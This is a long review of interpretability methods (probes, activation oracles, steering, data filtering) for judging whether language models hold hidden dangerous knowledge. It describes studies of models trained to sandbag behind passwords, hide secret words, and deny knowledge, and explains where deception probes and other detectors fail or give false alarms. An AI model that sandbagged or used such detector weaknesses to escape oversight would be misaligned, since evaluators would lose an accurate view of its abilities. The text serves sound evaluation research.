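Researchers turned to autoencoders because single neurons seemed impossible to interpret. A neuron is a unit within a layer that computes one number. It multiplies a fixed vector by that number and adds the result to the activations that later layers receive. Anthropic (2023) reported that many neurons respond to seemingly unrelated inputs. It gave the example of a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

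In 2026 several researchers argued that this view was too pessimistic. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons describe a model as sparsely as autoencoder features do. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles" and estimated that about 90 percent of the poles in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and notes that the figure depends on what counts as one job. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what neurons contribute as well as what activates them, and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or less of the cases they sampled.

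In one of their examples, a neuron in the model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the word "John" when the prompt concerns who wrote the fourth Gospel, and also when it concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. The neuron is easy to read, but it contributes only a name, so an assessor who saw it active could not tell from that who wrote the Gospel.

The number of neurons to read is another difficulty. In the parts of the network that one model selected for each token, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, kept only the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons, and the model's prediction error rose by just 2.9 percent. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to stay within the same rise in error. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number per token, about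 twenty times as many in the largest Gemma 3 model as in the smallest. Someone examining one of the most capable models would probably have to read many neurons for every token, even if each neuron's meaning were clear.

Neurons have the advantage of needing no extra training. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used selected neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labels. For a question as specific as whether a model can tell correct virology from incorrect, a probe trained on labelled examples is still likely to be better.

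### Changing an internal state

To learn whether a model relies on a piece of information, a researcher changes the internal state that carries it and observes the answer. Suppose the model correctly answers "John" when asked who wrote the fourth Gospel. The researcher asks it who wrote the third Gospel, which tradition credits to Luke, and saves the activations at one layer. The researcher then asks about the fourth Gospel again and replaces that layer's activations with the saved ones. If the answer changes from "John" to "Luke", the later layers were using something in those activations to choose the name.

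In a narrower version, the researcher removes only the part of h that lies along the direction defined by the probe's list w. If the model then gets worse at judging statements about authors, it was using what the probe had found. The probe's accuracy, however high, could not have shown that the model was using this information.

A model may also have more than one route to an answer. Shone and Dunlap switched neurons off and found that they usually had to change many of them to make a model get a fact wrong. So a model may still answer "John" after a researcher disables the neuron that usually supplies the name. They also found that the neurons involved generally represent concepts related to the fact, so an assessor could still read a fact spread across many of them.

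A change in the answer can be equally misleading, because a large enough disturbance will spoil any answer. Researchers therefore compare the effect with that of a random change of the same size and check that answers to unrelated questions stay the same. In steering, which adds a chosen vector to the activations, the vector may also supply the answer. For example, if a vector makes a model reply "John" to every question, that reply is not evidence that the model knew anything about the Gospel.

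When these checks succeed, the researcher can claim that the model uses a given state to answer a given kind of question. The test is harder to apply to a model that refuses every question, because it will keep refusing whichever Gospel's activations the researcher inserts. The researcher can often get around this by measuring the probability the model gives to "John" as its next word, even when another word is more likely.

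### Translating activations into text

The simplest translation yields single words. The Jacobian lens averages over many passages to estimate how changes in one layer's activations affect the model's later output. Researchers can then list the words that a particular activation makes more likely. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) used the lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* to argue that models keep a small set of representations available for report and flexible reasoning, alongside much more automatic processing. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe an improved lens in *Circuits Updates* that more reliably surfaces the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning. If "John" appeared near the top of the list while the model answered "Mark", the fact would be close to statable. Information that the model used only in automatic processing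 might never appear on the list.

Activation oracles give fuller answers. An oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made theirs from a copy of the model under study. The prompt contains a question and some placeholder tokens, and at each placeholder the researchers add an activation vector v from the original model to the oracle's own activation h:

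h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The double bars mean the length of a vector, so the formula scales v to the length of h before adding it. Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracles on about a million examples with known answers, such as what instructions a model was following, whether a statement was true, or which words came just before or after. They then tested the oracles on 20 models that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier internal method.

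An oracle's correct answer may not come from the activations it was given. Suppose an assessor inserts activations from the phrase "the fourth Gospel", asks the oracle for the author, and gets the answer "John". The name may have been in the activations. But the oracle began as a copy of the same model, so it could instead have reconstructed the phrase and answered from its own stored knowledge. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls this confound text inversion and notes that it makes oracles hard to evaluate. Such an answer would not show that the name was decodable from those activations, but it would still suggest that the original model's weights held the fact, much as retraining the model until it gave the answer would.

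Karvonen and colleagues avoided this problem by using facts that the oracle could not have learned. They trained models on biographies of 100 invented people, which included facts such as Maria Silva's favourite food being pizza. They built the oracle from the model as it was before this training, gave it the trained model's activations from the sentence "My name is Maria Silva", and asked about the food. The oracle was right about 14 percent of the time for three open models and 35 percent for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. Yet the trained models themselves answered over 80 percent of open-ended questions about these people correctly. They did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions of the same questions, so Karvonen and colleagues suspect that the activations did not encode the facts robustly.

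In this experiment the models stated facts that the internal method mostly failed to read, which is the reverse of the situation that worries assessors. So when an oracle or a probe fails to find a fact, that is weak evidence that the model lacks it. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that an oracle can also have blind spots for particular concepts after further training. An oracle's positive answers need checking too. Karvonen and colleagues report that their oracles often guess wrongly and are not trained to express doubt.

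A question can also lead an oracle towards a plausible reply. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, do without the question. They train a pair of models together. One, the verbalizer V, turns an activation vector into a few short paragraphs of text, and the other, the reconstructor R, has to rebuild the vector from the text alone. Training reduces the average of

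‖h − R(V(h))‖²

which is the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. The finished systems recovered roughly 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the activations. Nothing in the formula rewards text that is true, or even readable. It stays readable mainly because the pair first trains on ordinary summaries of passages, and because a penalty discourages it from drifting too far from normal language.

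The explanations often contain false details. One explanation of a passage on Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than specifics, and that true claims were more likely than false ones to recur from one word to the next. An explanation of the Gospel question that repeatedly mentioned biblical authorship and the name John would therefore deserve some trust. An assessor could also check claims about the question's wording against the question itself, but claims about what the model was thinking can't be checked that way.

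Researchers can test an explanation of a model's activations by changing the explanation and checking whether the model's output changes to match. In one test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the explanation of its activations at the end of that line suggested that it planned to finish on "rabbit". The researchers rewrote the explanation to be about a mouse, used a reconstructor to turn both versions back into activations, and added the difference between them to the model's own activations. The steering worked about half the time, with the model finishing on words such as "mouse" or "house".

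That edit might only have made the word "mouse" more likely in general. A second experiment avoided this weakness. The user asked for an odd number, but the prompt also revealed a reward for even ones, and the model usually gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and steered the model with the difference. It then gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change. The edit contained no number for the model to repeat, so the explanation had probably described something the model was using. A translated activation is a hypothesis about what the model encodes, and it becomes evidence of use only after a test of this kind.

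### Further training and added noise

Two other techniques intervene on the model's internals but produce behavioural evidence, because the tester reads only the model's answers. One is further training, which adjusts the model's weights. In 2024, researchers tried this on password-locked models, which they had taught to perform like weaker models unless the prompt contained a password. Training on a few good demonstrations without the password usually restored most of the hidden skill, often on subjects the demonstrations did not cover. Rewarding good answers instead of supplying them also often worked, but less reliably.

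A model might give the wrong author for every book of the Bible unless the prompt contains a password. If a tester trains it on the correct authors of twenty novels and it then names John, Luke and the other biblical authors, it must already have held those facts, because the novels could not have taught it about the Bible. The model can also now state them. For a capability threshold, this is stronger evidence than a successful probe, and the tester does not need a theory of what any activation means. The inference weakens as the training material gets closer to the test, because the model may then be learning the answers from that material.

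Other researchers in 2024 added small random numbers to a model's weights and repeated the test. Such noise usually lowers the score of a model performing at full ability, but it raised the scores of some models that were holding back, presumably because it disrupted the withholding more than the skill. Later results have been mixed, with noise failing to expose some concealed abilities. Further training has generally worked better, though it sometimes raises the scores of models that were hiding nothing. An unexpected rise under noise is a reason to investigate, but it does not identify the hidden knowledge or show how much of it remains hidden.

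Steering can produce either internal or behavioural evidence. A researcher who removes a probe's direction and counts the wrong answers uses behaviour to test a claim about an internal state. If a tester instead steers a model away from refusing and reports its score on the 200 virology questions, the conclusion is based on the answers and holds even if nobody understands why the steering worked. Under a rule that accepts only test results, a company could submit that score but not the probe's 80 percent.

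## Studies in which internals held more than outputs showed

The clearest measurements of a gap between what a model's activations encode and what it answers concern harmless facts, such as who wrote a book or which company built a vehicle. Studies of dangerous subjects are fewer and cruder, and most do not measure hidden expertise.

### Ordinary facts

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, put about 1,700 questions about authors, manufacturers, record labels and spouses to three open models of 7 to 9 billion weights, from the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. A single wrong answer is poor evidence of ignorance, because the model might answer correctly on the next attempt. Gekhman and colleagues therefore sampled 1,000 answers to each question, added the correct one if it was missing, and asked how well different methods could rank right answers above wrong ones. For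 one question, the knowledge that a scoring method finds is

K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all pairs of one right and one wrong answer)

Three of the methods use only the model's output probabilities. Two measure how likely the model is to write the answer. The third shows the model the answer, asks whether it is correct, and records the probability of the reply "True". Gekhman and colleagues compared these methods with a linear probe, which they trained on separate questions that the model could mostly answer.

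One question is which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma gives "BMW" a probability of 76 percent. Two of the candidate answers are right, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four are wrong. Gemma never wrote "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts. Pairing each right answer with each wrong one gives eight pairs. Output probability ranks three of them correctly, the "True" question five, and the probe all eight.

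The probe beat every output-based method for all three models and all four kinds of fact. Its K was on average 40 percent higher than that of the best output-based method, though the gap was 57 percent for Gemma and only 14 percent for Llama. On 9 percent of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had failed to produce it in 1,000 attempts. Under a stricter count, the figure was 7.2 percent.

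These results show that the answers were decodable, but it is less clear whether the models could have stated them under better questioning. Gekhman and colleagues count knowledge as hidden only if an internal method beats every possible output-based method, and they tested three output-based methods, with one wording of each question. The choice of method affected the results. The "True" question found more knowledge than the other two methods in every comparison, and it largely explains why Llama's gap was so small.

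About three-quarters of the probe's possible gain in accuracy also depended on someone supplying the correct answer. When Gekhman and colleagues used the probe to choose among answers the model had generated, accuracy rose from 21.2 percent for the model's usual answers to 23.7 percent. Adding the correct answer wherever it was missing would have raised accuracy to 32.0 percent.

A later behavioural study suggests that much of this knowledge is easier to reach than the probe results imply. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the passage leading up to that fact and checked whether it could complete the statement or answer a question about it. They then asked about the fact without the passage, in both directions. For example, a model may be able to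 say where Oasis played its first gig but not which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts. They failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them without reasoning first, but only 11 or 12 percent with reasoning. In models built to reason, reasoning recovered 40 to 65 percent of the stored facts that they could not recall directly, and at most 20 percent of the facts they had not stored. Reasoning therefore seems mainly to help a model recall facts it has already stored. Calderon and colleagues suggest that some of the "hidden knowledge" in studies of internals may likewise be knowledge that the right prompt or context would bring out.

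In testing for a capability threshold, a probe's success is therefore a reason to question the model differently before concluding that the knowledge cannot be elicited. Testers could allow reasoning, supply the surrounding context, or ask the model to judge an answer instead of producing one. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) describes another option, which is to give the model only the first token of the answer and compare the result with those from equally plausible but wrong first tokens. If any of these works, the company has behavioural evidence, which its framework already accepts. However, both studies tested single, harmless and mostly encyclopaedic facts, and recalling one is much easier than planning a laboratory procedure.

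### A clinical reading that rarely improved the answers

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar gap in medicine and tried to close it by changing the model's internal states. They gave 400 patient cases to the open model Qwen 2.5 7B and asked whether each contained a hazard that needed action. Physicians had judged 144 hazardous, and the model flagged 65 of these, or 45 percent. A linear probe on the model's activations had an AUROC of 0.982, meaning it would rank a random hazardous case above a random harmless one about 98 percent of the time.

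Basu and colleagues subtract 45 from 98 and report a gap of 53 percentage points between the model's knowledge and its behaviour. The two numbers are not comparable, since one measures ranking and the other measures detection at a single cutoff. The grading also made the model look worse than it was, because the program that searched each answer for phrases such as "call your doctor" missed the same advice when the model addressed it to a care coordinator. With a refined program, the share of hazards detected rose to 73 percent.

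Some of the probe's accuracy may have come from the makeup of the dataset. Half of the cases were vignettes written by a physician, 66 percent of them hazardous, and half were real patient messages, 6 percent of them hazardous. A classifier that recognised only the source of a case would label 80 percent of the cases correctly. The probe labelled 96 percent correctly, but a probe on the first layer, before the model had done much processing, had already reached an AUROC of 0.964, so much of the signal was probably in the wording of the cases. Comparing the probe with a classifier trained on the text alone would show how much the model's own computation added.

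The attempts at correction had little success:

- In a second model, Steerling-8B, which routes its computation through 33,732 named medical concepts, the best change to hazard-related concepts corrected 17 of 85 missed hazards but spoiled 25 of 47 correct detections. Changes to random concepts did about as well.
- In Qwen, a sparse autoencoder yielded 3,695 features associated with hazards. Fixing the 20 strongest at the levels typical of detected hazards did not change a single decision.
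- Adding a "correction" direction to Qwen's activations at one layer brought no net gain at normal strength, and a net gain of 11 cases at the highest strength tested.
- Steering Qwen along a direction that separated detected from missed hazards corrected 19 of 79 misses at the highest strength and spoiled 4 of 65 correct detections.

The steering result is the best evidence that the model's internal states could be used to improve its answers, but Basu and colleagues ran out of computing time before testing a random direction at the same strength. At half that strength, a random direction did more harm than good, while the chosen one helped. The chosen direction was also derived from the difference between hazards the model caught and hazards it missed, so its effect does not establish that the model used the information the probe decoded. The study therefore provides firm evidence that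 the information could be decoded but only tentative evidence that it could be used.

Basu and colleagues changed the model only while it was running. They note that further training might succeed where steering failed, and a person who had stolen a model's weights could train it further. The study therefore gives a company only partial support for arguing that a successful probe need not imply a capability that anyone can extract.

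### Models that refuse alike

Two models can refuse the same dangerous requests after very different training. In *DANGERLENS*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) created such pairs from Qwen1.5 models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion weights. Both models in each pair received the same safety training, but one was first trained on harmful examples. Afterwards, both complied with almost none of a standard set of harmful requests.

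For 800 prompts, Yang and colleagues then read the activations with a Jacobian lens at four points in each response and took the top 20 words it listed. A language model that was not told which version the words came from picked out those that named a harmful goal or a means to it, as distinct from those that only recognised a danger. People checked a sample of its relevance judgments and confirmed 107 of 110 explicit hazard terms.

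The versions with harmful training had more such words, but the differences were small. The largest average difference, in the 4-billion-weight model, was 0.106 words per list, or about one extra word for every nine or ten lists of 20. A simpler lens found smaller differences, and none in the smallest model. When Yang and colleagues trained both versions on the same harmful material, the previously exposed version started to comply sooner.

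Here the internals differed where the refusals did not, but the difference was in access to concepts. In one example, the lens found the word "phishing" behind a refusal. A model needs that concept to understand the request, but it can have the concept without being able to write a convincing fraudulent message. The concepts were decodable, and perhaps close to being expressed, but this does not establish that either version could complete a harmful task. The later training is behavioural evidence, and it is more informative about what someone with the weights could get the model to do.

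DeLeeuw (2026), in *BioRefusalAudit*, tried to measure how deep a refusal goes in biology. This was the work of one independent researcher over a hackathon weekend, with small models and 75 prompts, and its results are preliminary. DeLeeuw describes each response by five weights, s, for how far it refuses, complies, partly complies, hedges or evades. Five more numbers, f, record how active the model's features are in categories such as biology, hazard and refusal. A fitted table T converts the response into the internal pattern one would expect to accompany it, and the divergence score is

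D = 1 − cos(f, Tᵀs)

D is 0 when the expected and actual patterns point the same way, because their cosine is then 1. A high D on a refusal might mean that hazard-related features stayed active while the model refused.

On the model Gemma 2 2B, D was higher for prompts close to hazardous biology than for harmless ones, but the order reversed when DeLeeuw fitted T on prompts with a different framing. The feature labels were also unreliable. DeLeeuw had chosen features by statistical association, and many responded to general technical vocabulary. In a follow-up with 100 harmless biology prompts, there were 82 cases in which "refusal" features were active but the model answered. For a second model, Gemma 4 E2B, DeLeeuw trained a new sparse autoencoder and found a clear gap in D between answers and refusals, but did not validate the autoencoder as a detector of hazards.

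DeLeeuw states that the audit does not measure capability. It also does not establish even the first of the five claims about hazardous knowledge, because a model with no dangerous knowledge can still give a shallow refusal.

### Knowledge removed or never learned

Some developers try to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model, which is called unlearning, instead of only training the model to refuse. Several groups, including Deeb and Roger (2024), have tested unlearning methods by training the model further. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues reviewed this work in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) and concluded that changes to finished models rarely alter the stored knowledge deeply enough to prevent its recovery. In their own tests, further training quickly undid one of the best existing methods, even when the training text was unrelated to biology. That text could not have taught the model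 the missing facts, so the weights must still have held much of what the method was supposed to suppress.

The retrained models could state the answers, so a low score on an unlearned model can mislead an assessor who does not try further training.

O'Brien and colleagues instead kept the knowledge out from the start. They used a list of terms, and in some versions also a classifier, to remove documents related to biological threats, then trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch on what remained. The stricter filter removed 8 to 9 percent of the documents. The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests. On harmless biology questions used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge, they scored at about chance when they had to assess each answer without seeing the others.

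They did better on multiple-choice questions, but that format can reward guesswork. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option scores 46 percent on the original benchmark, compared with 25 percent for random guessing among four options. They therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. The 200 virology questions in the opening example would need the same filtering. Otherwise, if a probe scored 80 percent, part of that score might come from the length or style of the correct options.

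The filtered models could still use dangerous information when they received it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 further questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract in the prompt. With the abstract, the filtered models performed well. A model may therefore lack a fact and still help a user who can find it or who connects the model to a search tool. A probe's failure to find a fact thus cannot support a rule-out on its own, even if the model does lack the fact. O'Brien and colleagues add that a model with a search tool may provide little uplift, because the user could have searched without the model.

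The filtered models also withstood more than ten times as much hostile retraining as earlier safeguards had. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) later challenged this result in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They argued that missing information does not guarantee slow relearning, and found that the filtered model's advantage could disappear, at least in their runs and within their training budget.

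O'Brien and colleagues did not examine how a lack of knowledge shows up inside the network, and released their models partly so that others could. The models would make a good control for the virology probe. If the probe did equally well on the filtered and unfiltered versions, its accuracy would probably come from cues in the questions. If it worked only on the unfiltered version, there would be much stronger evidence that it had found knowledge of virology.

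Filters also make mistakes. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports that when the classifier from *Deep Ignorance* catches 98 percent of hazardous documents, only 44 percent of the documents it flags are hazardous. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes filtering as promising but notes its cost, errors and possible harm to data quality. Even a perfect filter might not be enough, because a model may infer dangerous knowledge from harmless documents. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists this as an unresolved question.

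Evo 2 is a model that reads DNA sequences instead of prose. Its developers excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms from its training data. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) introduced a set of tests called BioRiskEval to measure what the model could still do with such viruses. In one test, the model has to rank mutations by their measured effects. On a scale where 0 means no relation to the true ranking and 1 means a perfect match, Evo 2's output scores reached about 0.03, while a linear probe on its activations reached 0.159. The probe's result was close to that of ESM 2, a protein model whose developers had not filtered out these viruses.

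The comparison favours the probe because Wei and colleagues trained it on 5,600 mutations with known effects, whereas they scored ESM 2 by its outputs, without such training. They did not probe ESM 2, so the result does not show that the filtered and unfiltered models encode equal amounts of knowledge. A probe of a Llama chat model not trained on DNA sequences reached about two-thirds of Evo 2's score. Much of the Evo 2 probe's performance therefore came from the labelled examples and from patterns that an unrelated network could also pick up. The remaining third is better evidence that Evo 2 had learned something relevant from the permitted data.

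Another test used the probe to predict how severely strains of one virus affect mice. At the best layer, its predictions correlated with the measured values at 0.46, 77 percent higher than the best Llama result. Wei and colleagues had only 37 examples for training and 332 for testing, and did not compare Evo 2 with an unfiltered biological model on this task.

Both results show only that information can be decoded from the model's activations. Such information is easier to put to use in a biological model than in a chatbot, however, because scientists routinely attach a small predictor to a biological model's activations and use its predictions. The probe is therefore a way of using the model, and anyone with the weights and suitable labelled data could do the same. Wei and colleagues nevertheless describe the correlation in the mutation test as modest, and do not think the model's present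 abilities are readily exploitable for malicious purposes.

### The missing link to uplift

None of these studies measured what people achieved with a model's help, so none links an internal reading to uplift. The physicians in the clinical study labelled cases but did not use the model's advice to treat patients, and the people in the DangerLens study only checked words. An assessor cannot yet say how much more a novice would accomplish with a model on which a probe scores 80 percent than with one on which it scores 60 percent.

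An experiment could test whether internal readings are useful for setting thresholds. Researchers could take pairs of models with similar test scores but different internal readings, and randomly assign novices to work with one or the other on a harmless laboratory task. The readings would be useful if they predicted the novices' success better than the test scores did. Suitable pairs would be hard to find. A filtered and an unfiltered model, for example, would differ in their answers as well as their activations, and those answers alone could explain any difference in the novices' results.

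## How often internal evidence is wrong

An assessor who wants to act on a probe needs to know its false-alarm rate (the share of models lacking the knowledge that are flagged) and its sensitivity (the share of models with the knowledge that are flagged). The probe's 80 percent accuracy on the virology questions gives neither, because it was measured across questions put to a single model, and a threshold decision is about the model as a whole.

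### Probes that learn the wrong thing

A probe is itself a small learning system, so it can score well by learning the task from its training labels without finding much in the activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a check for this. Their probes looked at the activations for a word and had to name its part of speech, one of 45 categories. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random category and kept it fixed, so that "cat" might count as a preposition wherever it appeared. The language model could not have learned these categories, so a probe gets them right only by recognising each word and memorising its label. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

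selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe on activations from ELMo, an early language model, correctly named 97.2 percent of the real categories and 71.2 percent of the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A larger probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent, a selectivity of 4.5. The larger probe was 0.1 points more accurate on the real categories, but its score on the random ones shows that it could memorise arbitrary labels. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 units raised its selectivity to 16.6 and barely reduced its accuracy. Accuracy and selectivity also ranked ELMo's layers differently. Probes on the first layer were 0.6 points more accurate than probes on the second, but 5.4 points less selective.

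An assessor could adapt the check to virology by giving each virus a random label and training the same kind of probe to predict that label on new questions about the same viruses. If the probe did about as well on these labels as on the real ones, its 80 percent would deserve little trust. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a similar control. Its probes predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning will lead to the right answer when copied elsewhere. States from early in the reasoning do so more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat their controls, so they had detected more than position.

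Control tasks assume that activations cannot encode the random labels and that any success on them is therefore due to the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes this. One probe tested in the paper named 74 percent of the random categories correctly, which would make it the least selective of the group, although other tests had suggested it was the most selective. Low selectivity is a good reason to distrust a probe, but it doesn't give the probe's error rate.

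A probe can also pass this kind of check while detecting only the topic or the wording. Researchers working with the open model Olmo 3 7B took prompts about violence, financial crime and other harms from one dataset and ordinary instructions from another, and computed the direction in the activations from the average harmless prompt to the average harmful one. Even at a checkpoint close to random initialisation, this direction separated new prompts with an AUROC of about 0.9. A network that has barely begun training has no concept of financial crime, but the harmful prompts used different words from the harmless ones, and different words produce different activations even in a random network.

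When the researchers rewrote the test prompts with different vocabulary, the scores at early checkpoints fell to between 0.6 and 0.8, then rose with further training. Differences in sentence structure between the harmful and harmless prompts could also raise the early scores. This work was exploratory, but it suggests that any company with its own early checkpoints could easily test a probe by running it on them. If the virology probe also scored 80 percent on a nearly untrained copy of the model, it would not be detecting anything the model had learned about viruses.

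Tools that translate activations into text go wrong in a different way, by inventing details. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) examined four natural language autoencoders Anthropic had released for open models. They split each explanation into separate claims and had a language model check each claim against the original model's input text. Between 76 and 93 percent of the claims were unsupported or contradicted. Yet the explanations were informative enough that a language model given only an explanation could pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96 percent of the time.

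In one example from Lek and colleagues, the source text gave a singer's stage name and then his real name, Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation correctly indicated that a real name was coming but contained the wrong names, "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". An assessor looking for dangerous knowledge mostly needs details this specific, such as a particular strain, temperature or reagent. Lek and colleagues also found that the explanations contained more invented content as training made them better at reconstructing activations. A modified training method slowed the increase.

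A claim with no support in the text might still describe something the model was computing. Lek and colleagues did not test for that, so the 76 to 93 percent is not a false-alarm rate for hidden knowledge.

Activation oracles, models that answer questions about another model's activations, don't indicate how confident they are in their answers. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026) compared five ways of estimating that confidence, using models trained to keep a secret word. Asking an oracle to state its confidence as a number was not informative. The best method was to list the possible answers in advance and have the oracle score each one. An assessor can do this for a known pathogen, where the candidate methods are in the literature, but probably not for a novel one. Without a list, the best measure of confidence was how often twenty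 sampled answers agreed.

### Knowledge that the tools miss

A linear probe reads one direction at one layer, so it misses knowledge that the model stores in a more complicated form or at another layer. A sparse autoencoder can detect only the features it has learned, so a concept without its own feature will not appear in the results. Training can also teach a model to evade detectors that read its activations.

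Even a perfect detector will find nothing if the model never activates the knowledge. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, where they trained three kinds of model to use a secret but deny knowing it. One gave hints about a secret word, one followed an instruction hidden in a simple code, and one tailored its advice to the user's gender. The researchers gave a small auditing model a single exchange and the output of one tool, and had it guess the secret.

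Reading the activations usually helped the auditor in ordinary exchanges, but the internal tools helped less when the user had asked for the secret outright. Cywiński and colleagues attribute this to the model's ability to refuse a direct question without retrieving the secret, in which case the activations do not contain it. The same could happen on the 100 virology questions that the model in the opening example declined to answer. If a probe found nothing there, the model might have detected a forbidden topic and refused without retrieving what it knew.

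A purely behavioural method worked best. The researchers wrote the first words of the model's reply, something like "My secret is:", and let the model finish. This and a related technique exposed the secret more than 90 percent of the time in two of the three settings. They worked less well on the secret word because training had strongly suppressed the English word, but asking for it in another language helped.

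Cywiński and colleagues also ran the internal tools on the original models, which had no secret. The readings generally didn't help the auditor and sometimes misled it. This is evidence that the tools had detected the secret in the trained models and not just supplied a plausible guess. In an earlier version of the experiment, the researchers had trained two of the models only on material related to the secret, which filled the activations with traces of it and made the tools "unrealistically effective" on the secret word. They fixed this by mixing in ten times as much unrelated conversation. Any test of a probe on a model with recently planted knowledge could overstate the probe's effectiveness in the same way.

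### Blind tests

The most demanding test so far is a game that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran with two other organisations. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes how one team prepared five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on some tests, and a second team tried to identify those two without knowing how the models were trained. Unlike most research on detection, the game included models that did not do this, and the first team was allowed to make them look suspicious.

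Two of the models were sandbagging. Cedar imitated a much weaker model on almost everything unless the prompt contained a password. Oak underperformed only on hacking exercises, and only when the list of available tools had its usual indentation. The models that were not sandbagging included Baobab, which overused double negatives; Maple, which sometimes switched language in the middle of its reasoning; and Yew, a small model padded to look like a larger one.

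In the first phase the investigators had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, vary the prompts and probe the activations, but could not train the models. They caught Oak but accused all three innocent models, and they missed Cedar, naming it the only model fit for release. In the second phase they had another 80 hours and could train the models. They caught Cedar and cleared Maple, but no longer accused Oak and still accused the other two innocent models. Their hit rate was one in two in both phases, and their false-alarm rate fell from three in three to two in three.

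These are the rates of a team that combined several methods. Taylor and colleagues state that ten models (five of them from a practice round) and one team of investigators are too few to estimate a rate for any single method. They do report how each method performed on each type of model:

| Method | Cedar | Oak | Innocent models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts | Found nothing suspicious | Found odd failures, but could not rule out an honest cause | Frequent false alarms |
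| Varying the prompt | Smaller gains than on some innocent models | An 8-point gain, which led the team to flag it | Gains as large as on the sandbaggers |
| Deception probes | Raised scores on many tests | No useful signal | False alarms on Baobab and Maple |
| Training on one correct answer | Large gains, which exposed it | A 35-point gain, but only in a trial after the game | Some gains, including 10 points for Baobab on science questions |

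The probes did better than the other methods available in the first phase. The investigators had trained them to distinguish a model's activations when it was pretending to be honest from its activations when it was pretending to be dishonest. Cedar's readings were high across many tests, and after the game Taylor and colleagues confirmed that the readings fell when the password unlocked the model's full ability. But the investigators did not trust the probes enough to follow them. Double negatives set off the probe on Baobab, and nobody found a clean way to subtract the effect. Maple seemed deceptive only because the team had compared it with too small a sample of ordinary conversation. Oak's probe was broken, which the team discovered when they instructed Oak to underperform and the readings did not rise.

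Training on a single worked answer restored the full performance of both sandbagging models on the tests where they had been holding back. This behavioural evidence was the strongest in the game, but it also produced false alarms, because a worked answer can improve an honest model. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers use such training to remove any sandbagging, without having to find out whether there was any. That may be enough for a capability threshold, since the company mainly needs to know how well the model performs at its best.

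Taylor and colleagues tried other internal methods only after they knew the answers, and these were no more decisive. Adding noise to the weights raised the best score by an average of 9 percent on tests where a model was holding back, but also by 4 percent on tests where it was not. They also used a sparse autoencoder and found features for hedging and errors in the sandbagging models. But on the same tests, the strongest feature in the ordinary Llama model was about refusing unethical requests, although the model had refused nothing. An investigator could easily have mistaken this for evidence that the model was holding back.

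It is unclear whether the game was harder or easier than assessing a real model. Its makers tried to deceive the investigators, which an honest company would not do. But the rules barred them from training the models against internal detectors, and Taylor and colleagues suspect that models with planted passwords are easier to unlock than models that decide for themselves to hold back.

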